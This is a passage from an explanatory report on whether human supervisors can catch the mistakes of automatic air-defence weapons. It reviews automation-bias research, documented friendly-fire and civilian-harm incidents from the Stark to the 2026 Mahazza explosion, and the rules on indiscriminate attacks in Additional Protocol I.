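Software could explain why it chose a target, for example by showing that the object is flying low and fast towards the ship. Explanations reduced distrust of the AI in *Black Box Warfare*, and Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. This helps if soldiers are rejecting good advice, but a supervisor of an automatic gun has to spot bad targets, and greater trust could make that harder.

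The abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations, which could help a supervisor with enough time to think. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation drawn from the same radar data also has the label's weakness, so for the business jet it would correctly list three reasons to treat the jet as a missile.

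**Confidence displays** would show the software's confidence level, such as 60% or 99%. The aircraft tests provide some indirect evidence, because the researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. For the matched members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

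So trained people may pay more attention to this kind of information. But doing so didn't help them in the experiment, because the advice from every adviser was right or wrong at random. A confidence display helps only if the number it shows is lower when the software is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can produce confident but wrong outputs in another. In that case, a supervisor who relied on the display would trust the weapon even though it was wrong.

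The strongest argument is for a second data source, because it adds information that can contradict the label. If a camera let the supervisor in the example reduce mistaken vetoes from 2% to 0.2%, while still catching 60% of the wrong engagements, the supervisor would interrupt 2 defences instead of 20 to prevent 3 mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question the machine's output and check it independently.

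But the second source has to fail at different times from the first, and the supervisor has to look at it. A camera may be useless in fog. The failures that people missed in the flight simulator were visible, since others caught them when those others had no other tasks. The layout of the controls matters too. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Putting the camera image beside the track would probably help, because the supervisor could check it at a glance instead of searching through menus.

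**Varied automation** has direct experimental support. In the 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when the routine's reliability changed every ten minutes. Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A navy wouldn't make a missile defence less reliable to keep its crew alert, but it could vary the supervisor's work, for example by having them classify some tracks before the software's label appears. Requiring approval for each shot except in emergencies, as the US Navy reportedly does with Phalanx, might have a similar effect. But the 1993 experiment varied how reliable the automation was, not how much work people did themselves, so it supports these ideas only indirectly.

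In a drill with planted errors, instructors would slip a few wrong targets into a simulated attack and see whether the supervisor stopped the weapon from engaging them. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not cure complacency, but practising with a machine that always works may only teach people to trust it. Planted errors would at least show them how it fails. The cadet results offer some hope for military training in general, but they do not come from drills of this kind. CSET recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system, and these could include a drill.

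Drills could also measure the rates assumed in the worked example. Instructors would need roughly 90 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 750 correct engagements to estimate a 2% rate of mistaken vetoes to within 1 point. Those numbers are large for one supervisor but feasible across a fleet. Supervisors who know that a drill contains planted errors will probably watch more closely than they would on a quiet night at sea, so the measured catch rate would be closer to a best case than an average.

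## What happened when supervised air defences hit the wrong target?

Militaries publish very little about how often supervisors catch a weapon's mistakes, so most of the public evidence comes from accidents. The two best documented happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total.

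### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at a little under 18,000 feet.

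A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado jet. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles partly by their flight path, and the descending jet met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

The battery then sent an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

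The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The published summary does not state which mode the battery was in. It says the crew launched the missile, which suggests somebody approved the shot. It also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning largely cut off from its headquarters rather than under computer control. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

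The crew had no evidence against the label on the screen, which was probably a bigger problem than lack of time. They had a minute, far longer than the nine seconds or so that the F-15E's weapons officer needed over Kosovo. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than the ones Iraq had, and it did not focus on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been a serious risk, because if the threat had been a real anti-radiation missile, it would have been flying at the crew's own radar.

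British and American investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. It also thought Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The British list is more useful for judging supervision because it helps explain how a crew could follow its training and still kill two allies.

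### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this added a human approval to a system that was otherwise set to fire by itself.

On 2 April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot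 under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no missile, and the seeker detected a Navy jet. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought down the F/A-18C of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. White died instantly.

The extra safeguard failed because its operator did not realise that the order to get ready was also the order to fire.

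An operator could in principle still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry found that there was enough evidence after launch to end the engagement, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Even if the evidence existed somewhere in the system, a director who had not meant to fire would first have had to realise that a missile was in the air, and then find a reason to doubt the target. Hawley does not say how many seconds the director had to do this.

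The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without the Air Force's specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from the fighting. Patriot launched no more interceptors in that phase of the war, but luckily Iraq had no more ballistic missiles in the air for it to stop.

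### Two of eleven engagements

Patriot performed well against real missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

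Including the two friendly jets, Patriot had 11 engagements, of which 2 (18%) were friendly fire. Hawley gives the same fraction but is not quite right to describe all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, because Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. If the 11 were a random sample of Patriot's engagements in that kind of war, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 52%, because the sample is so small.

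The rate is far lower per friendly flight. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board thought the roughly 60 Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny. The rate per sortie is useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery, but 2 in 11 is more relevant to a supervisor looking at a track that Patriot has selected as a target.

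Both rates can be true because friendly flights outnumbered the nine missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, keeping friendly fire to 1% of Patriot's engagements would have meant shooting down no more than about one friendly jet per 450,000 sorties.

Critics also thought the successes made Patriot look better than it was. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Patriot faced none of the Scuds that had troubled it in 1991, only slower missiles that were easier to hit. It also failed against Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. But it argued that they were still fairly demanding targets because of their short range and the wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical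 weapons.

The board also recorded a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. People can misidentify targets even when an automatic weapon doesn't contribute to the error.

### What Hawley found about the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as nearly 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the laboratory's work on the question, was not surprised by the accidents.

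Hawley had seen the problem building since 1991, when crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds in the Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army left that war very confident in the system, then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode. The laboratory published a version in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*, with A.L. Mares and C.A. Giammanco as co-authors. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

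The laboratory's study found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. Training concentrated on what the Army's own board called "rote drills", and crews who completed them counted as ready. The Army had treated supervising an automatic system as an easier version of operating one by hand. Hawley regards it as a different and often harder job, because supervisors have less to do from moment to moment but must understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. They also lose practice, and they are slower to notice when something unusual happens and to take over.

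Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining the phrase. The people who built and used them would say they met the requirement even when it meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. Directive 3000.09's definition of a supervised weapon is similarly unclear about what human control requires.

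This is Hawley's personal account, the Army had ignored his warnings, and his theory rests on only two accidents. He also admits that specialists can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often. The best supporting evidence comes from later tests of new Patriot software. After 2003 the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews to question how Patriot had classified a track, but the same sort of incident still occurred in the tests, especially when they departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

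*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes Patriot's computer malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that changes to the Army's culture and structure would not have prevented the malfunction. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon leaves serious testing until it is too late to redesign anything. Engineering and organisation each seem to explain a different step in the F/A-18 shootdown. Better engineering might have removed the false track, and a director who understood the mode might have kept the launchers on standby.

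### Two warships in the Persian Gulf

The frigate USS Stark, by contrast, failed to stop a real attack. Two Iraqi missiles hit it in May 1987 while its Phalanx was on standby. The crew knew about the approaching Iraqi jet well before the attack and warned it by radio, but did not expect it to fire. They learned of the first missile only when a lookout saw it, seconds before it struck.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the gun was at the stern, the missiles came from ahead, and the ship did not turn to give the gun a clear line of fire. The crew had plenty of time to switch on the gun and turn the ship while the jet was approaching, but they did neither because they had decided that the jet was not a threat.

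After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement, making it clearer that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. Less than 14 months after the attack, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain may well have had the Stark in mind, although nobody can say how much it affected his decision.

A person, not the computer, decided to fire on the airliner. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both civilian and military aircraft. The crew tagged the plane as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain approved the launch of two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

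The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the plane was climbing, and the plane was sending a civilian transponder code. This information could have stopped the attack, but the crew misread it or never put it together. The Aegis displays showed a plane's altitude but not whether it was climbing, so an operator had to compare successive readings. The system had also given the plane's track a new number and reused the old one for a different aircraft, which may have been descending when someone looked up that number. *Machine Failing* counts the Vincennes among its cases of software choices that raised the risk of an accident, though it accepts that human error played a part.

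For several minutes someone could have vetoed the attack, and anyone in the control room could have questioned the label. The plane did not answer the crew's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military distress frequency that an airliner would not have been monitoring. Its silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

Other air defence crews have made similar mistakes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the operator's role in air defence, examines Iran Air 655 alongside the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iran's investigation of the Tehran case blamed a missile battery's failure to realign its equipment after moving, which made the airliner seem to be approaching from the wrong direction. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the operator had poor communications with people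 who might have caught the error. He could not reach a commander and fired without permission, killing all 176 people aboard.

### Phalanx accidents

Close-in guns are a better test of the veto because some were firing automatically. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was selecting targets automatically and fired a burst at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was seriously hurt.

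A supervisor on the Jarrett would have had almost no chance of stopping the burst in time, and could only have stopped the gun from firing again. The crew also had good reason to leave the gun alone with a real missile in the air.

During the same attack, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down one of the missiles after Michael Riley, who was in charge of the ship's air defence, correctly identified it. He had well under two minutes to decide whether a radar contact was a missile or one of the American A-6 jets that had been flying home along the same route, and the two looked almost the same on the screen. Riley judged that it was a missile but could not fully explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who later studied the case, thought Riley had noticed that the contact first appeared farther from the coast than a jet would have, because it was flying lower. A skilled person can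 sometimes get more from a sensor than its display makes explicit, though Riley did not know for hours whether he had been right.

In October 1989, a Phalanx on the US cargo ship El Paso hit a target drone in an exercise. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun apparently still treated it as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, killing one person and injuring another. The supervisor would have needed to realise within a second or two that continuing to fire at the drone had become dangerous.

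In June 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for the ship during an exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. This is a less clear example of automatic failure, because the investigation blamed an officer who had given the order to fire before the jet was out of the gun's reach. There was no surprise attack, and everybody knew that a friendly aircraft was ahead of the target. The officer could have prevented the accident by waiting, without a better sensor.

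### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

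As with the Vincennes, a person decided to shoot, and the published accounts do not suggest that Aegis was firing by itself. The Navy's investigators held the commanding officer responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that the decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information at hand. The accident is therefore better evidence about approving a shot than about vetoing one, but a supervisor on a ship with an automatic weapon would have faced the same misleading picture.

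TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how that picture went wrong. The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it was down that night. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also unreliable. To let a helicopter land, the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

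Several independent sources had therefore become unreliable at roughly the same time. The crew still believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so when the jets did not show up as friendly, this seemed to be evidence that they were not. It would have been safer if the crew had known that they had no identification at all. Air Force Times reports that they also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

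Other people could have supplied the missing information. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) partly attributes the mistake to a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge it firmly enough. The crew also had little practice with the rest of the carrier's group. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's mission.

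The attempts to stop the shooting also went badly. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who was running the group's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times. TWZ adds that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the second launch. But an automatic battery with plenty of ammunition could have fired many more times in five minutes.

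This incident was an exception in a long and mostly successful defence. A chart in the investigation shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, and no US warship is known to have been hit. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 120 SM-2s in that campaign, so the two fired at Super Hornets were roughly 1 in 60. That is a better ratio than Patriot's in 2003, but the comparison is loose because the Navy ratio is based on missiles fired and the Patriot ratio on targets.

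### The incidents of 2026

The largest friendly-fire loss of 2026 may not have involved a supervised air defence system. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, during the US war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many readers would take that phrase to mean a ground-based missile battery.

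Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the shootdown suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single jet fired three missiles, one at each F-15E. If the reports are right, a pilot selected the targets, so the case doesn't show whether a supervisor can stop an automatic weapon. The same goes for an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, cites CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft was responsible.

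A laser incident in Texas is more relevant to local defence. In late February the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone was "seemingly threatening", in the phrase that Funk and Toropin (2026) quote, but members of Congress said that it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. (Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, dates the incident to 26 February, while Reuters (2026) dates it to the 25th.)

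Border officials had themselves fired a laser near Fort Bliss earlier that month, without hitting anything, according to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The Pentagon had let them use it, but nobody had told the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace over El Paso for a few hours. The two government agencies were using drones and anti-drone lasers along the same stretch of border.

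It is not publicly known whether the Fort Hancock laser was in an automatic mode, how long its crew had, or whether anyone tried to contact the border agency first. "Seemingly threatening" suggests that a person made a judgement, but it could also describe a computer's label. If the agency had shared its flight plans, the crew would have had the kind of independent information a supervisor needs.

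By September the military was describing a border laser as a success. Officials told CBS News (2026) that it had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity fell by three-quarters. But a count of drones destroyed includes any that were hit by mistake, and in February it would have included one of the government's own.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers the cases in which a ship, a battery or a ground-based laser made the mistake.

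| Case | Mode or human role | Time available | Information that could have corrected the mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Phalanx on standby | Minutes to prepare, then seconds | The crew had tracked the jet but misjudged its intentions | 37 dead |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain approved the shot | About 7 minutes from take-off | Civilian transponder code and a climbing track, both misread | 290 dead |
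| El Paso, 1989 | Phalanx apparently re-engaged by itself | Probably a second or two | Position of the other ship | 1 dead, 1 injured |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx choosing targets automatically | Probably seconds | Position of the Missouri and its use of chaff | 4 rounds hit, no serious injuries |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Officer ordered fire | No urgency, as it was an exercise | The crew knew that a jet was towing the target | Jet lost, crew survived |
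| Tornado, 2003 | Crew launched, exact mode not public | About a minute | Very little, with a poor link to headquarters | 2 dead |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, with launchers on standby | Not public | Disputed: the Army board thought there was enough to abort | 1 dead |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Commanding officer approved the shots | About a minute covered both launches | Radio calls, and faulty IFF and data links | 1 jet lost, 1 near miss |
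| Fort Hancock laser, 2026 | Not public | Not public | The border agency knew that the drone was its own | Drone lost |

Shortage of time only partly explains the cases with the most detailed records. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the airliner had a minute or more, and the Yugiri's officer could have waited. Time was clearly too short only for the two Phalanx guns that fired by themselves. But the list probably understates how much time matters for close-in guns. They are rarely in automatic mode, and friendly aircraft seldom fly straight at a ship at missile speed, so there have been few chances for an accident.

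Very few of these accidents involved a supervisor who failed to veto an automatic weapon. The clearest case is the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18, and even there a person set off the engagement by mistake. In most of the others, somebody approved or ordered the shot. Crews use approval far more often than supervision with a veto, so these cases don't show that approval is more dangerous. They do show that requiring approval isn't enough to prevent a wrongful engagement. A person who approves a bad shot after a minute's thought would be unlikely to veto the same shot.

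The greater difficulty is that successful vetoes seldom become public. The Register quotes an account from the 2003 war in which a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!" Crews and technicians failed to stop two wrongful Patriot engagements in that war. If they stopped 18 others, they caught 90% of the mistakes, but the public would have seen the same two wrecks if they had stopped none.

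Even the accidents that become public are only partly described. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report, including what happened to the people responsible. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the evidence a crew missed look more obvious than it was. These cases can't provide a failure rate for human supervision or show whether supervision is improving.

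They are more useful for finding weaknesses that recur. In its 2005 report, the Defense Science Board wrote that the military's encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, and that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Nearly 20 years later, faulty IFF helped to mislead the crew of the Gettysburg. The Tornado probably never sent a reply, while the Gettysburg had trouble handling the signals it received, but in both cases the crew saw a friendly jet that did not appear to be identified. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers, TWZ reports, so crews on other ships had been relying on the same faulty check.

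## Does supervision keep the effects from being indiscriminate?

Most of the wrongful engagements on public record hit friendly forces. The law on indiscriminate attacks protects civilians, so a crew that mistakes an allied jet for a missile probably hasn't broken that law. The law is much more relevant when a weapon hits an airliner or wreckage falls on a house.

### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes its text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Under Article 49, any violence against the enemy is an attack, "whether in offence or in defence". A gun that fires only at incoming missiles therefore carries out attacks, and the protocol has no exemption for local defence like the one in US policy.

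Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it is of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction, for any of these reasons:

- nobody directs it at a specific military objective
- it uses a weapon or tactic that people cannot direct at one
- it uses a weapon or tactic whose effects people cannot limit as the protocol requires.

Article 51(5)(b) also treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call such an attack disproportionate.

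Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. Paragraph 2(b) comes closest to a legal duty to veto. It requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The paragraph does not specify who must do this, so the duty could fall on a supervisor as well as a commander.

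These rules cover fighting at sea or in the air only where it may affect civilians on land. They all apply to wreckage that lands on a town. For an airliner over open water, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. The special law of air warfare also applies. The ICRC describes it as governing only attacks on targets in the air and the protection of aircraft.

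The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel and Iran are not parties either. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to all three. Milanovic and Sivakumaran's *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* recounts that the ICRC published a study in 2005 listing 161 customary rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) matches many of them to the protocol, including Rules 11 to 13 on indiscriminate attacks and Rule 14 on disproportionate ones. The US government criticised the study's method in 2006, but for an American gun crew the dispute is mostly about details, because the government accepts the main duties: to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid disproportionate attacks and to take feasible precautions.

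### An unlawful weapon, an unlawful use and a mistake

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if people cannot direct it at a military objective, or limit its effects, in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A ship's gun that fires at fast missiles over open sea passes this test easily. The ICRC doubts that a weapon would pass if it keeps learning after activation, because its users could not predict what it would hit, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

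Adding a supervisor would not obviously make such a weapon meet the test. The person and the weapon together might meet it if the person could reliably block every wrong target. But the supervisor would always need enough time and information to catch mistakes, and real supervisors often have neither.

People can also use a lawful weapon indiscriminately. The ICRC gives the example of activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In air defence, a captain might put a gun in automatic mode beside an airport, knowing that departing jets could meet its criteria for a threat. On the ICRC's reading, the captain would break the law by activating the gun, even with an alert supervisor at the console. Activating it without knowing what else might trigger it would also be unlawful.

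The protocol's tests concern what people could have expected, checked or noticed at the time, so a crew that hit an airliner by mistake after making every feasible check may not have broken the law. A crew that skipped an easy check is in a weaker position. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had not loaded the codes for one identification signal. If the aircraft had been an airliner, one legal question would have been whether loading them was feasible.

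### How a defensive weapon harms civilians

The most obvious way for a weapon's effects to be indiscriminate is for it to engage the wrong object. A supervisor can recognise this error only with information that contradicts the label the weapon has given the object, and then needs enough time to act. If a flight schedule or camera could feasibly have provided that information, failing to use it may breach the duty to verify the target.

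A weapon can also hit the right object and still hurt people, because the pieces have to land somewhere. Several cases from the Gulf in 2026 show this:

- Gulf Times' *Three injured by falling debris after interception operations* (2026) reported three injuries in Qatar in July.
- In September, debris from a Houthi drone killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in Taif province, Saudi Arabia, according to the Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026).
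- Debris from a ballistic missile injured one person in southern Saudi Arabia and damaged several vehicles and a prayer room, Xinhua's *1 injured, property damaged by ballistic missile debris* (2026) reported in October.
- Hindustan Times' *Iran says targeted 2 US Patriot radar systems in Bahrain* (2026) described damage from falling shrapnel in November, with no reported casualties.

The reports give no sign that anyone chose the wrong target. They also do not identify the weapons' modes, so they are evidence about debris and not about supervision. But they illustrate harm that a supervisor can often foresee and seldom prevent. A supervisor can see from a map that there are houses below, but stopping the shot lets the missile continue, perhaps towards more people. After the interception, nobody can stop or steer the wreckage, which takes about 14 seconds to reach the ground if dropped from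 1,000 metres, ignoring air resistance.

The legal question is proportionality. Suppose that shooting down a drone over a suburb has a 1 in 20 chance of killing one resident, while letting it through has a 1 in 2 chance of killing ten soldiers. An expected loss of 0.05 civilians would be hard to call excessive when shooting down the drone saves an expected five soldiers. If the drone were heading for an empty storage shed and a low interception would probably kill two people, firing would be much harder to justify. Few supervisors could work through this in five seconds, but a commander can do it beforehand, when deciding where the gun may fire.

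The protocol allows civilian harm to be weighed only against *military* advantage. Read literally, this means that when the drone is heading for a crowded market, the shoppers' lives don't count in favour of firing, which can't be sensible. A better reading is probably to compare the civilian harm with and without the interception, though the text does not state this explicitly.

**Missed shots** can also kill people where they land. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian interceptor fired during a Russian attack. A supervisor can know in advance what lies behind the target, but can't recall a gun's rounds. The land-based Phalanx's self-destructing rounds do more to reduce this danger, and using them is the kind of choice of means that Article 57 requires. An operator can abort a Patriot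 interceptor in flight, but first has to notice that it has missed or gone astray.

A gun may also keep firing after something goes wrong, as a Phalanx apparently did in 1989 when it fired again at a falling target drone and hit another ship. A supervisor has the best chance of helping in such cases, because they can see and hear a gun firing at nothing. The first burst may already have done the damage, but the supervisor can prevent the next one. It is harder to notice that a missile battery is launching at false tracks, since each launch looks like a normal engagement.

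### The explosion over Mahazza

An explosion in Bahrain could fit almost any of these descriptions. It happened over the Mahazza neighbourhood early on 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Airwars, which records civilian harm, cites a resident who told a reporter that a neighbour had a thigh injury and his son had wounds near his eyes.

US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone for the damage in Bahrain. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, used a video of the launch, satellite images and photographs of the damage to trace a Patriot interceptor to a battery about 7 km away. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the battery was American. The interceptor exploded roughly 11 seconds after launch, no higher than about 240 metres.

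Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved, but said it had hit a drone in mid-air and saved lives. Reuters could not establish whether there was a drone. Three outside experts found no reason to dispute the researchers' conclusion, according to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026).

Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations, and the law would treat them very differently.

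| Explanation | What an operator could have done | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The battery fired two interceptors and the second malfunctioned (the researchers' preferred explanation) | Notice the low path and abort within about 11 seconds | Whether anyone had reason to expect the fault |
| The interceptor hit a real drone low over the houses | Refuse to fire at that height and place | Whether the expected harm was excessive |
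| The battery fired at a false radar return | Check a second source before launch | Whether the crew did everything feasible to verify the target |
| The interceptor missed, and the drone exploded over the houses | Very little after launch | Whether firing was a reasonable choice at the outset |

The researchers thought the last explanation unlikely because it required too many coincidences. They called firing over the neighbourhood irresponsible if either the second or third explanation was correct, because the interceptor endangered residents as much as a drone would have.

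If the interceptor had malfunctioned, the operator could in principle have aborted it. But an operator who took nine seconds to react, like the American weapons officer over Kosovo, would have had about two seconds to spare. By then the interceptor would have been close to the houses, and destroying it there could have scattered wreckage over some of the same streets.

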